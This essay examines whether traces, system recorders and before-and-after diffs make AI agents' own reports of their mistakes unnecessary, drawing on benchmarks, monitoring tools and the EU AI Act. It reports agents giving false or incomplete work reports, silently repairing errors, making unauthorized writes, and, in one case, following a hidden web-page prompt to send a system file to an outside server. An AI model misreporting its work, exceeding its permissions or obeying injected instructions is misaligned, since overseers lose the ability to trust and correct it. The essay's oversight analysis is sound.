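# Infrastructure logs and AI agents' own reports of their mistakes: does one make the other unnecessary?

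## The records an agent leaves and the question they raise

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool call is one request to a program or service, with its arguments and its result. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent can run commands, edit files, query a database or send email, then read the result and choose its next step. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as usually consisting of a language model, a framework that executes the tools, and a control loop that manages the prompts and tool calls. Programmers use agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI to write and maintain software, and some companies let agents run statements against live databases.

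Agents sometimes change the wrong thing, and the change stays after the session ends. A user can find out from records kept by the software and services around the agent, which the model did not write, or from the agent's final message about what it did. If the outside records are good enough, does anyone still need the agent to report its mistakes?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, which provides records outside the agent's own reports. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing EU safety law. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

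### What one run leaves behind

The central record is the trace, an ordered list of an agent's tool calls and their results. The software that runs the agent records each call as the model makes it. The model writes the command inside an entry but can't control whether the command appears in the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases a study of 5,851 real coding sessions on the fact that the software, not the model, writes the log. Products that collect, store and display traces are called observability platforms.

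A system recorder is a log that the operating system, a file monitor, a mail server or the database itself can keep outside the agent's software. It can record what the trace misses. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the trace has one entry for a script that ran successfully, while a system monitor records a process writing to a file.

An environment diff is the difference between the state of files, databases or accounts before and after a run, which a program computes from two snapshots. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by agents working on customer-service and IT-support databases, uses a typical procedure. It dumps the full final state, matches each row to its earlier version by its identifying key, and compares the two, allowing for columns that change by themselves. The diff does not show when events happened or in what order.

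Two further records are the model's reasoning text and the full context. Reasoning text is what the model writes to itself before acting. The software might not store it, and it might not reflect what drove the action. Only 11.5% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection contained any, and its median length was 40 characters, which they take as a sign that the stored text consists of summaries. The full context is everything in the working session: instructions, tool calls, results, commentary and any stored reasoning text.

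The work report is the agent's message to the user about what it did and what resulted. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action. The report therefore often becomes their main account of what changed, and other agents that pick up the work later depend on such accounts too. A disclosure is an agent's unprompted statement that it made a mistake or caused an unintended effect. Many work reports are long and accurate but contain no disclosure, sometimes because there was nothing to disclose.

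### An invented run

In an invented example, a company keeps 10,000 accounts in one table, and a user asks an agent to delete the 200 that are test accounts. The agent deletes 230 rows, notices the mistake, restores 28 from a backup and reports "removed the 200 test accounts". The table now holds 10,000 − 230 + 28 = 9,798 rows instead of 9,800, so two real customers are missing.

| Record | Who writes it | What it holds of this run |
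| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | The software that runs the agent | The delete command and its result (230 rows), then the restore command and its result (28 rows) |
| System recorder | Here, the database | Each deletion and each restored row, with the time and the account that the agent used, if the log goes down to single rows |
| Environment diff | A program that compares two snapshots | 202 missing rows: the 200 test accounts and two others. No sign of the 28, if they came back unchanged |
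| Reasoning text | The model | Perhaps a remark about the surplus, perhaps nothing |
| Work report | The model | The removal of the 200 test accounts |

The report is true, since all 200 test accounts are gone, and a check that looks only for false or unsupported claims could pass it. But it omits the error and the attempt to fix it. An agent makes a silent repair when it undoes or patches its own error without mentioning it. In this run, the repair also missed two rows.

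### The redundancy claim

The redundancy claim holds that an agent's disclosure adds nothing if the external records are good enough. The customer table is an easy case for this claim. The trace contains both numbers, 230 and 28, and anyone who knows that the task concerned 200 accounts can find the shortfall by subtraction.

The strongest form of the claim that logs make agents' own reports unnecessary assumes a log that leaves nothing out. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines such a log. A rule selects the actions to account for, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. For every selected action the agent executes, the log must contain an entry that ties together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at that moment, and the action's position in the session. If any party, including the agent or its operator, later denies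 or alters any of these, a verifier will reject the entry and locate the change. With such a log, an agent's own report cannot reveal a selected action that the log has not already recorded.

Recording also slows an agent only slightly. AgentSight, which watches an agent's network traffic and system activity from outside its code, slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average and by 4.9% at worst. The test used one coding agent on one server, with three runs per task, and these figures exclude the cost of storing the logs and paying someone to read them.

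A record's value as evidence also depends on who wrote it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that a record carries weight when its writer was present at the event and is separate from the agent, and proposes that the services an agent deals with sign receipts for its actions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) is harsher, calling an audit that rests on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Both arguments also raise doubts about some traces. If a fault or an attacker can corrupt the software that runs the agent, the trace that software writes is suspect too. The strongest version of the redundancy claim therefore relies on system recorders and environment diffs, and treats the trace as useful but weaker evidence.

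The work report, by contrast, is generated text with a poor record of accuracy. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Reports can also be incomplete. Those in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) set small open-weight models to work on nine database engines and measured damage only from the state before and after each trial. They advise operators to compare the two states to find what to restore, rather than trust the agent's report.

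That is good advice, but it doesn't show that agents' reports are redundant. A report that can't be trusted on its own can still add information, just as a tip that no court would accept as proof can still lead an investigator to evidence. Disclosure would be redundant only if people could use the external records alone to work out where to look and what to look for, as well as to confirm what they find.

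### Events and mistakes

The opposing argument is that a log records what happened, but whether it was a mistake depends on what the agent was supposed to do. The entry "230 rows deleted" would be the same if all 230 rows had been test accounts.

Kaya and colleagues encountered this problem. With the databases in their default configuration, 392 trials ended in permanent loss of protected rows, and in 215 of those the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of the 215 (154) came from one task, which listed the five tables that the application uses, omitting the backup, and told the agent to remove anything else. The study's scoring rule, fixed in advance, counts the deletion as damage because an operator relies on a backup. The researchers note that the agent was following its instruction literally, and they publish a second count without these cases. The statements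 and diffs are the same in both counts, and only the interpretation of what the user wanted differs.

The difficulty is worse because an agent's own error rarely looks like one from outside. In *SecondChance*, a benchmark of what agents do after they go wrong, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) give the example of an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line and gets a success message from the tool. To collect real errors, they ran a mechanical screen over 4,568 recorded task attempts and flagged 1,886 state changes that departed from a reference solution. They treat each flag as only a candidate error, since a departure may be a legitimate alternative. When a case they selected was doubtful, they checked it against the user's request, the applicable policy and the information available at the time.

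A defender of the logs can reasonably reply that the purpose can be written down too. An authorization set lists the changes that the user permitted, in a form that a program can compare with the changes the agent made. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores agents this way on email, calendar and ticket tasks. If W is the set of successful writes, A the writes that the user authorized and B a small allowance for bookkeeping, then the unauthorized changes are W \ (A ∪ B), the writes in W that are in neither A nor B. The calculation does not use the agent's written account. Of the runs that reached the user's goal, 12.8% contained unauthorized writes.

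For the customer table, A would be "delete the rows marked as test accounts", and the two lost customers would appear in the result of the subtraction. The opposing claim therefore shows only that logs need a statement of purpose beside them to reveal mistakes. The benchmark includes such a statement for each of 201 tasks. A user who types a single sentence to an agent has usually written nothing so exact, and much of the disagreement is about how often the difference between that sentence and a full list of intended changes matters.

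Some questions about the invented run survive even with a perfect authorization set.

- Why 230? The trace contains the condition in the delete command. Suppose it was "email address contains test", which also matches a customer called Testa. That explains the 30 extra rows, but it leaves open whether the model misread the request, misunderstood the table or took a shortcut.
- When did the agent notice? (The word is shorthand: the surplus, once it was in the context, changed what the model did next.) The restore command sets a latest possible time. If a count before the deletion had already returned 230, the agent may have had the warning in front of it and gone ahead, or the number may have had no effect until later.
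- Did it believe the repair complete? It may have miscounted the surplus as 28. Or it may have found that the backup was older than the two newest customers, and left them out of its report. The trace could look much the same either way, and the user would have good reason to treat the two agents differently.

The agent could address the last of these directly by disclosing, "I deleted 30 real customers, restored 28 and could not find the other two in the backup." Because that sentence would be generated text, the user would still want to check it against the table.

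### Detecting, explaining, bounding

People want three things from a record of a mistake, and the redundancy claim may hold for one and fail for another.

They want to detect the error, and outside records are good for this. A diff and an authorization set reveal the two missing customers whatever the agent reports, as long as somebody took the first snapshot and checks the result. The agent's disclosure could still save time by prompting somebody to check. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The directory already showed 10, but the agent listed it and corrected the count only after the user asked how 6 had become 14.

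They want to explain the error so that they can change the instruction, the permissions or the model. The same directory listing shows the correct number but not where 14 came from. An explanation needs the steps that led to the error and, if available, some account of why the agent took them. Reasoning text and disclosure might supply that account, but both are the model's own words and may be inaccurate.

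They also want to know how far the damage extends, including to things nobody has checked yet. If deleting a customer also deleted that customer's orders, the 28 restored rows may be back without their history, and a diff of the customer table alone would not reveal it. To set a limit on the damage, they need to show that nothing else changed, and a log can support that only for what it covers. Zhao distinguishes between a log's integrity and its completeness. Signatures can protect integrity by making changes to the entries detectable, but no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded.

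Yang and colleagues' data give a hint that an agent can admit a mistake without the records showing what it was. The researchers collected 395 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, the surviving records did not establish the state of the work, so even with the admission, the researchers could not determine exactly what was wrong with the claim. Admissions made under challenge are weaker than unprompted disclosures. The researchers also worked from transcripts and could not restore the original environments, so a diff taken at the time might have settled some of the 56 cases.

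## What traces and system recorders capture by design

An investigator can use a log to settle questions only about what it records, which depends on where the recorder is placed. A tool call starts as a request in the model's reply, which reaches the user's machine over the network, often through a gateway (a server that a company places between its agents and the model provider). The software that runs the agent reads the request and carries it out, sometimes by calling an outside service or starting programs on the machine. An operator can record any of these stages.

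### Four places to record an agent

| Where the recorder sits | What it typically writes | What it misses | Who could alter or lose the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the agent's software | Tool name, call identifier, time, duration and success; arguments and results if someone switches them on | What a script or program does once the call has started it | Anyone who can change the software or its settings; a crash can lose entries |
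| Gateway to the model | Model, token counts, delays and errors; prompts, replies and requested tool calls if it stores content | Whether a requested call ran; local work; traffic that takes another route | The gateway's operator |
| Tool or service | The request, its status and the service's own identifier; in a database, perhaps the changed rows | The user's instruction, and whatever the agent did elsewhere | The service's operator, who also decides how long to keep the log |
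| Operating system | Processes with their parents and command lines; file access and network connections | Which tool call led to an event; effects on other machines | The machine's administrator; a slow recorder can miss events |

Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared three of these records for the same tool calls. He ran the coding agent Claude Code on Windows, sent its traffic through a proxy, collected its exported log, and recorded every process that Windows started. In the control run, the agent wrote a short text to a file, and the three records agreed. The exported log had a success flag and the size of the command's output, but not the output itself. The Windows record had full command lines but no call identifier, and it held about 900 process events for a session with one tool call.

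Holmwood then tried to make the records disagree with a command containing a variable that stands for the computer's name. The network record and the exported log kept the variable, while the operating system's record had the actual name, because the shell filled it in just before running the command. If a delete command took its folder from a variable, the trace would not show which folder the agent had emptied.

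In another run, the text the agent had to write contained a semicolon followed by the word "calc". The agent didn't put the text in quotation marks, so the shell treated the second half as a command and opened the calculator. The network record and the exported log showed one successful call. The operating system's record also showed the calculator and 26 processes that Claude Code had started on its own, including version-control commands and a search for other editors. An accurate report from the agent would probably have omitted the calculator too, since a model learns about a call's effects from the result it gets back.

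Records can also show success when nothing was done. Holmwood connected a tool that only returned a success message, and both upper records showed a successful call with no matching process or file. He wrote the prompts to produce such cases and tested only one product, so his results don't show how often the gaps matter in ordinary work. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also describes gaps in traces, which may lack generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes without their own logging.

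### What OpenTelemetry stores by default

OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes common formats for traces and other operating data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to what an agent's software records, so that different observability platforms can read the same trace. The conventions are unfinished and have moved to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), where Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release by 21 August 2026.

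The basic unit of a trace is a span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. Model calls and tool calls have their own spans underneath, so the spans in a run form a tree. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) found that a typical run produces tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in a representative run of a database assistant.

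Each field on a span has a requirement level. At the lowest level, opt-in, the software leaves the field out unless someone asks for it. The table below applies the rules for tool calls in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* to the invented run, in which an agent deleted 230 customer rows instead of 200 and restored 28.

| Field | Requirement level | Value for the delete call |
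| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation name | Required | `execute_tool` |
| Tool name | Recommended | The name of the database tool |
| Call identifier | Recommended if available | A string that ties the call to its result |
| Error type | Required if the operation ended in an error | Absent, because the deletion succeeded |
| Arguments | Opt-in | The delete statement and its condition |
| Result | Opt-in | 230 rows deleted |

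With default settings, the trace of that run would show two consecutive successful calls to a database tool. It would not include the numbers 230 and 28, so nobody could subtract them to find the shortfall. The case seemed to support the redundancy claim only on the assumption that the trace included the opt-in fields.

OpenTelemetry also treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large, and by default records none of them. A default trace would therefore omit an agent's disclosure of a mistake along with the mistake itself. Operators who want this content can put it on the spans, which the conventions consider suitable for testing environments. For production, where volume or privacy is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content separately and keeping a reference on the span. Wang describes the content fields in the new repository as opt-in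 too.

Many operators record more than the default, but they have to choose to do so before a mistake happens. Langfuse, an observability platform, stores the input and output of each span, subject to filtering. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, keeps every action and its result so that someone can replay the session.

Even a trace with every opt-in field switched on leaves out some causes of failure. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18. The standard spans don't show how old the memory was or how it entered the model's reasoning. The conventions include an event for a quality score, but Wang points out that a separate evaluator has to produce it.

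### AgentSight: joining requests to effects

A trace records what the model asked for, while a system recorder captures what the machine did. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "semantic gap" between intent and action, and their recorder, AgentSight, tries to close it in four steps.

1. It reads the traffic between the agent and the model. AgentSight uses eBPF, a technology for running small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The programs attach to the encryption library, so they capture prompts before encryption and replies after decryption.
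2. It records system events such as program starts, file openings and network connections. A filter follows the tree of processes that the agent starts and discards the rest.
3. It links events to model replies by three clues: the event comes from the agent's process tree, it follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or it contains the same file name, address or command.
4. It passes the linked events to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model writes an analysis and gives a confidence score.

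AgentSight works even if the agent's software logs nothing. In the invented run, it could capture the user's request, the delete statement and the row counts, because all three pass between the agent and the model.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, they asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model judged that the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal. In the second, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model traced the loop to the repeated tool error. In the third, six coding agents worked on one repository, and the 3,153 merged events showed them waiting for one another and retrying because of locked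 files.

These are demonstrations, with no count of false alarms or missed problems. They also involve behavior that looks odd from the events alone, such as a password file leaving the machine during a software build, whereas a delete statement that matches 30 rows too many looks like any other.

The fourth step also makes AgentSight weaker evidence that logs make agents' own reports unnecessary. One reason for preferring logs was to avoid relying on generated text, but AgentSight's final output is text generated by a second model. That model played no part in the original mistake, and readers can check its analysis against the 37 events. Still, anyone who acts on the analysis without reading the events is trusting a model's account of what happened.

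### AgentLoupe: following effects after the agent has stopped

AgentSight cannot link an agent to an effect that comes too late. For example, an agent might add a job to the machine's scheduler and exit, and the scheduler might run the job an hour later. The new process would belong to the scheduler's process tree, which AgentSight's filter excludes, and would start long after AgentSight's half-second limit. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder built for such cases.

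AgentLoupe also uses eBPF to read model traffic, but it gives each new prompt a number and attaches that number to whatever the agent touches. A child process inherits the number from its parent. A file gets it when a labeled process writes to it, and any process that later opens or runs the file gets it too. Network connections carry it in the same way. AgentLoupe can therefore link a prompt to a delayed effect without relying on timing or similar wording.

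In one case study, an agent installed a scheduled job that later opened a remote connection, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the request that had created the job. In the other, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file that coding agents read when they start. A later session followed the instruction, and the label on the file linked the two sessions.

Labels of this kind can help show how far an error spread. If an agent puts a wrong value in a configuration file, and a nightly program reads the file and changes other files, AgentLoupe could list those later changes, which a comparison made right after the session would miss. But its labels are stored in one machine's kernel, so they wouldn't carry over if the wrong value were copied to a database on another server. Bao and colleagues also haven't measured how often labels spread to processes the agent didn't affect, or how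 often they fail to spread when they should. If a hundred programs read a labeled file, all of them may get the label, including those the wrong value didn't affect. Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe ends by giving its trace to a language model for a risk analysis.

The recorders' overhead varies by task. Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead again alongside that of their own tool, using similar tasks but different hardware and a newer version of Claude Code.

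| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% slower | 4.5% slower | 4.5% slower |
| Writing code | 4.9% slower | 2.5% slower | 8.0% slower |
| Compiling | 0.4% slower | 1.7% slower | 7.7% slower |

An agent takes a different number of turns each time, so with only three runs per task in the first study and five in the second, differences of a few points may be noise. Recording can also slow work much more than it did in these studies. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested a recorder designed to work across operating systems without relying on kernel access. On Linux, its median slowdown ranged from 62.3% to 408.8% across three workloads, so the most affected workload took about five times as long as it did without recording.

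Wong and Chen are also more cautious about linking. A wrong link can cause one agent to be blamed for another's action, which they consider potentially worse than leaving the cause unknown. Their optional matching step links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. In their tests, it correctly made no link when several recorded processes fitted. But when the record of a competing process was missing, it linked the command to the only one left, so a gap in a log can produce a false entry in the reconstruction.

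### Why logs end up incomplete

Wong and Chen's portable recorder samples the running processes at intervals, so it can miss one that starts and ends between two samples. A crash can also leave a gap in the record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that requests a support ticket. The ticket service creates the ticket, but the agent's software crashes before saving the result, so the trace shows a request without an outcome. If the software restarts and tries again, the customer may get two tickets. The service's own log would show whether the first ticket was created, if someone can match the log entry to the request.

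Operators also discard some traces deliberately, often keeping only a sample to save storage. OpenTelemetry lists certain fields to supply at the start of a span so that software can decide then whether to keep it. For a tool call, the only such field is the operation name. The decision to keep a span is then made before the result is known, so it can't favor, for example, a deletion that removed too many rows. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, advises operators to store raw content only for sampled runs, failed runs and debugging. An agent's mistake often returns a success message, in which case the run's content would be stored only if the run happened to be sampled.

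Recording systems may cut long entries short. OpenTelemetry lets software truncate individual messages, and AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 kilobytes of each encrypted record, though it marks the records it cuts. Some systems also discard old entries. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, keeps only a rolling window of recent log lines, with no searchable history. If someone discovers a mistake after the window has moved past it, those logs no longer contain any record of it.

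Operators have a good privacy reason to remove content, since tool arguments can contain passwords, personal data and company secrets. AAIF recommends removing these before the data leaves the trusted environment. Its sample span for a search keeps the tool's name and a short summary of the result but blanks out the arguments. Redacting the invented run in the same way might keep "230 rows deleted" but remove the condition that explains why. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that keeping everything would expose workers' actions and users' private records to people who don't need them. It proposes limited views of a common record for different purposes, which would preserve evidence for a dispute without opening the whole log to everyone.

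Even when every system keeps a complete log, the logs can be hard to combine into one account. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch* describes an invented request to send a quarterly report to a company's finance chief. The chat program, the agent, the email tool and the email provider each log their part under a different identifier. An investigator has to match the entries by user and approximate time, and can easily pick the wrong one when a session contains several calls. Holmwood avoided this problem in his test by putting a marker in the text of each command, which ordinary users don't do.

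Shared identifiers are becoming easier to pass along. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and its specification of 28 July 2026 sets the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from one program to the next. AAIF explains that with these fields, a single tree can cover the agent, the tool and the services behind the tool. Every program along the way still has to pass the identifier on, and the tree will have no records from a tool that doesn't log anything.

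An agent's disclosure could fill only some of these gaps. The agent could have reported a tool result when it arrived, even if the operator later dropped, shortened or blanked it out, but it has no information about an effect that never came back to the model, as with Holmwood's calculator or a job that runs after the agent has exited. Storing fuller content helps with the first kind of gap, and more logging at the operating system helps most with the second. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, describes the existing data from agent systems as often unreliable, incomplete or lacking in meaning, so we can't yet take either improvement for granted.

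### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, to log events. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Many coding agents would normally fall outside the high-risk category, as would an agent that tidies a customer table.

Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organization that uses it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For other systems, it doesn't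 specify whether a log must contain a tool call's arguments or result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Six months is much longer than a short rolling window, but keeping logs longer doesn't recover content the software never recorded.

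The Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for a human approval or for the action it covered. An operator could therefore follow the conventions and still have no record of who approved a deletion.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The provider must report to the national authority once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider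 must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

None of these articles requires an agent to give its own account of a mistake. Articles 12, 19 and 26 concern automatic records, and the provider submits the report under Article 73. An investigator may read the agent's messages if someone has kept them, but providers and the organizations that use their systems could meet all these duties even if the agent never disclosed an error.

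## What a before-and-after comparison of the environment shows

An environment diff shows what changed between the start and end of an agent's run, so an investigator doesn't have to work that out by interpreting each command in the trace.

### How a program computes the difference

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, give an exact version of the calculation. Their benchmark has agents work in seven simulated applications, including a shop, a chat program and a stock-trading service. The program compares three versions of every stored value: the old one, the one the agent left, and the correct one from a reference solution. It skips values such as timestamps and random identifiers, which vary without affecting whether the result is right. It then counts:

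- T, the values that had to change (correct ≠ old)
- M, the values that had to change and now match the reference (correct ≠ old, new = correct)
- M_b, the values that should have stayed the same but didn't (correct = old, new ≠ correct)

The completion rate is M/T and the "misbehaving rate" is M_b/T. A run passes only if the completion rate is 1 and the misbehaving rate is 0. For the invented customer table, counting whole rows, T and M are both 200 and M_b is 2, so the run has a completion rate of 1 but fails because its misbehaving rate is 0.01. A wrong value in a field that had to change lowers the completion rate but doesn't add to M_b, because M_b counts only collateral changes.

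A before-and-after comparison is strong evidence of unwanted changes because it shows them whatever their cause. If two customers are missing who shouldn't be, they appear in the diff whether the agent misread the request, a shell filled in the wrong variable, or a script did something that the trace omits. But M_b also requires the correct version, which two snapshots alone don't supply.

### SABENCH: subtracting what the user permitted

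SABENCH, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, replaces the single correct version with an authorization set. It calculates collateral damage as W \ (A ∪ B), the successful writes (W) that are neither authorized (A) nor covered by the bookkeeping allowance (B). SABENCH describes each write by its tool, action, target, changed fields and whether it reaches anyone outside the workspace. The only rule in B lets an agent mark an email as read if it also does something else to that email, such as replying to it or archiving it. Every calendar and ticket write needs explicit permission.

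Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one occurrence of a recurring meeting. The agent cancels it, then cancels the whole series.

- W = {cancel the occurrence, cancel the series}
- A = {cancel the occurrence}
- B = ∅
- W \ (A ∪ B) = {cancel the series}

The goal condition requires only that the agent cancel the requested occurrence, so a check of the goal alone would pass this run.

The 201 tasks come from 47 templates, each with a trap in the starting state. The trap may be a second email that fits the user's description, a look-alike message from another sender, a meeting with outside guests, or a linked ticket that the user didn't mention. Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

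| Runs | Share with unauthorized writes |
| --- | --- |
| All 2,211 | 15.2% |
| The 1,972 that met the goal | 12.8% |
| The 495 on ambiguous tasks | 38.8% |
| The 1,477 that met the goal of an unambiguous task | 4.1% |

The 4.1% figure, which excludes ambiguous tasks, is a better estimate than 12.8% of how often an agent finishes a clear job and also changes something it shouldn't. In an ambiguous task the agent should ask a question first, so the authorization set is empty and any write counts as damage. These tasks also have no goal condition, so the benchmark counts all 495 runs of them as having met the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and caused damage.

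The high rate on ambiguous tasks is still informative, because the instructions told every model to ask when a request was unclear. Models with similar success rates also differed widely in how often they caused damage. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and caused damage in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 met it in 87.6% and caused damage in 23.9%. The eleven models predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the rates may not hold for newer agents.

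### What different checks catch

SABENCH extracts the successful writes from the trace, replays them in order on the starting state, and checks the goal against the result, instead of taking a second snapshot. It does this because a goal check on the final state usually tests only whether the requested conditions hold, so it passes runs that did something extra. Other benchmarks address this by inspecting more of the final state.

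| Benchmark | What the program compares | What it catches | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SABENCH | Writes from the trace with a list of permitted writes | An extra change, even one that the agent later reverses | A change that no recorded tool call describes |
| Thinkingbox | The final databases with one reference state | Wrong, missing or extra records and values | A false final message, in most tasks |
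| STAGE-Claw | The final state of real applications with checks written for each task | Work that exists only as text or in the wrong kind of file | An extra change that the task's checks don't cover |

The difference matters if, for example, an agent moves an email to the wrong folder and then moves it back. The final mailbox looks untouched, but both moves are in W and neither is in the authorization set. SABENCH can rely on the trace because every change in its simulated office goes through a tool call with a named target. But a coding agent's shell command can change many files without listing them, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* proposes that a version for coding agents take the writes from diffs and grant permissions for particular files and folders.

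*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, which has 507 tasks set in a shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm. The agent may take any route, but the final databases must match the reference. A program lists any differences field by field. On average, the main problem in 10.3% of a model's failed attempts was a write that succeeded but left the database in the wrong state. For example, an agent might update the wrong customer's record and then report success.

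Each model also attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. A clean diff after one run is therefore weak evidence about the next run, so an operator who relies on diffs needs one for every run.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real calendars, reminders, notes and email, with 40 tasks and 11 models. In one run, an agent wrote a good briefing on a company's competitors. It then put the follow-up appointments in a calendar file and the notes in a text file, but created nothing in the Calendar or Notes applications. Someone reading its output could easily have concluded that the work was finished, but the run failed the state check.

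To measure how much such failures matter, Liang and colleagues made a version of the tasks in which agents only described the changes in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6. These were new runs of altered tasks, so some of the gain may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, both scores rose, which supports checking the applications themselves rather than a description of the work.

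### Who writes the list of permitted changes

All three benchmarks depend on a specification that ordinary users rarely write and that is expensive to prepare. Each accepted STAGE-Claw task cost about $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build. Human reviewers rejected 6 of the 46 candidates. The Thinkingbox team inspected every task by hand and left out requests with several defensible outcomes. Real users often make such requests, which have no single reference state.

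People also disagree about permission when they have all the facts. For SABENCH, three annotators judged 106 possible writes without knowing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and 72 of those majorities matched the benchmark. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, about a quarter of the total.

In one SABENCH task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software timeout, and there is already an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the eleven models replied and also commented on the ticket. SABENCH counts the comment as damage, although some employers would expect a good assistant to add it. The overall damage rate depends on such decisions. It falls from 15.2% to 13.3% if the rules allow any further action on an object the agent already has permission to change, and to 7.6% if only writes visible to outsiders count.

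An agent can learn part of the authorization set by asking during the run. In a follow-up test on 115 tasks, telling GPT-5.4 to confirm before writing to outsiders or to anything the user hadn't named reduced its damage rate from 18.3% to 5.2%, but also reduced its goal rate from 95.7% to 79.1%. Part of the drop in goal rate may be an artifact, because SABENCH doesn't simulate a reply to the agent's question. A real user could answer and let the work continue.

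Without such a list, a diff supports the redundancy claim less well than the benchmark results suggest. The diff would show the ticket comment among the changes, but somebody would have to notice it and decide whether it was welcome. If the agent reported the comment, the user wouldn't have to search for it, though only the diff could confirm that nothing else had changed.

### What a diff leaves out

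An error that the agent reverses before the second snapshot leaves no difference, as with the 28 restored customers. Agents can also overwrite the evidence, as they did in trials with module shadowing, where a program loads a local file in place of a library with the same name. More frequent snapshots help. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe a system that can save an agent's files and running processes between tool calls, so that a user or the agent can return to an earlier version. System and database administration tasks took 1% to 3% longer with it. Snapshots between calls would still miss an error that a script makes and repairs within a single call.

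Planarian's method for databases doesn't depend on the timing of snapshots. It routes each change through an intermediary program that saves the original rows in the same transaction. In the customer example, the saved rows would include all 230 that the agent deleted, even after it restored 28 of them.

A diff can miss the effects of a message because they continue outside the system it covers. A snapshot of the mailbox may include a copy of the sent email, unless the agent deleted it, but it doesn't show whether the recipient read the message, forwarded it or acted on it. Restoring the mailbox wouldn't recall the message. Of the 421 unauthorized writes in SABENCH, 170 were visible to outsiders, but the benchmark doesn't estimate any resulting harm.

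Reading usually changes nothing, so a diff is close to useless for detecting breaches of confidentiality. An agent could read every customer's record, repeat one to the wrong person, and leave the database as it was. In one kind of hotel task in Thinkingbox, the agent must not reveal a confidential classification of the hotel, and the database is the same whether it does or not. Li and colleagues therefore added a check of the final message by a language model to 30 tasks. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes and then misdescribes them still passes. A log of database reads could help detect when an agent reads confidential records, and a record of the conversation could help detect when it discloses them.

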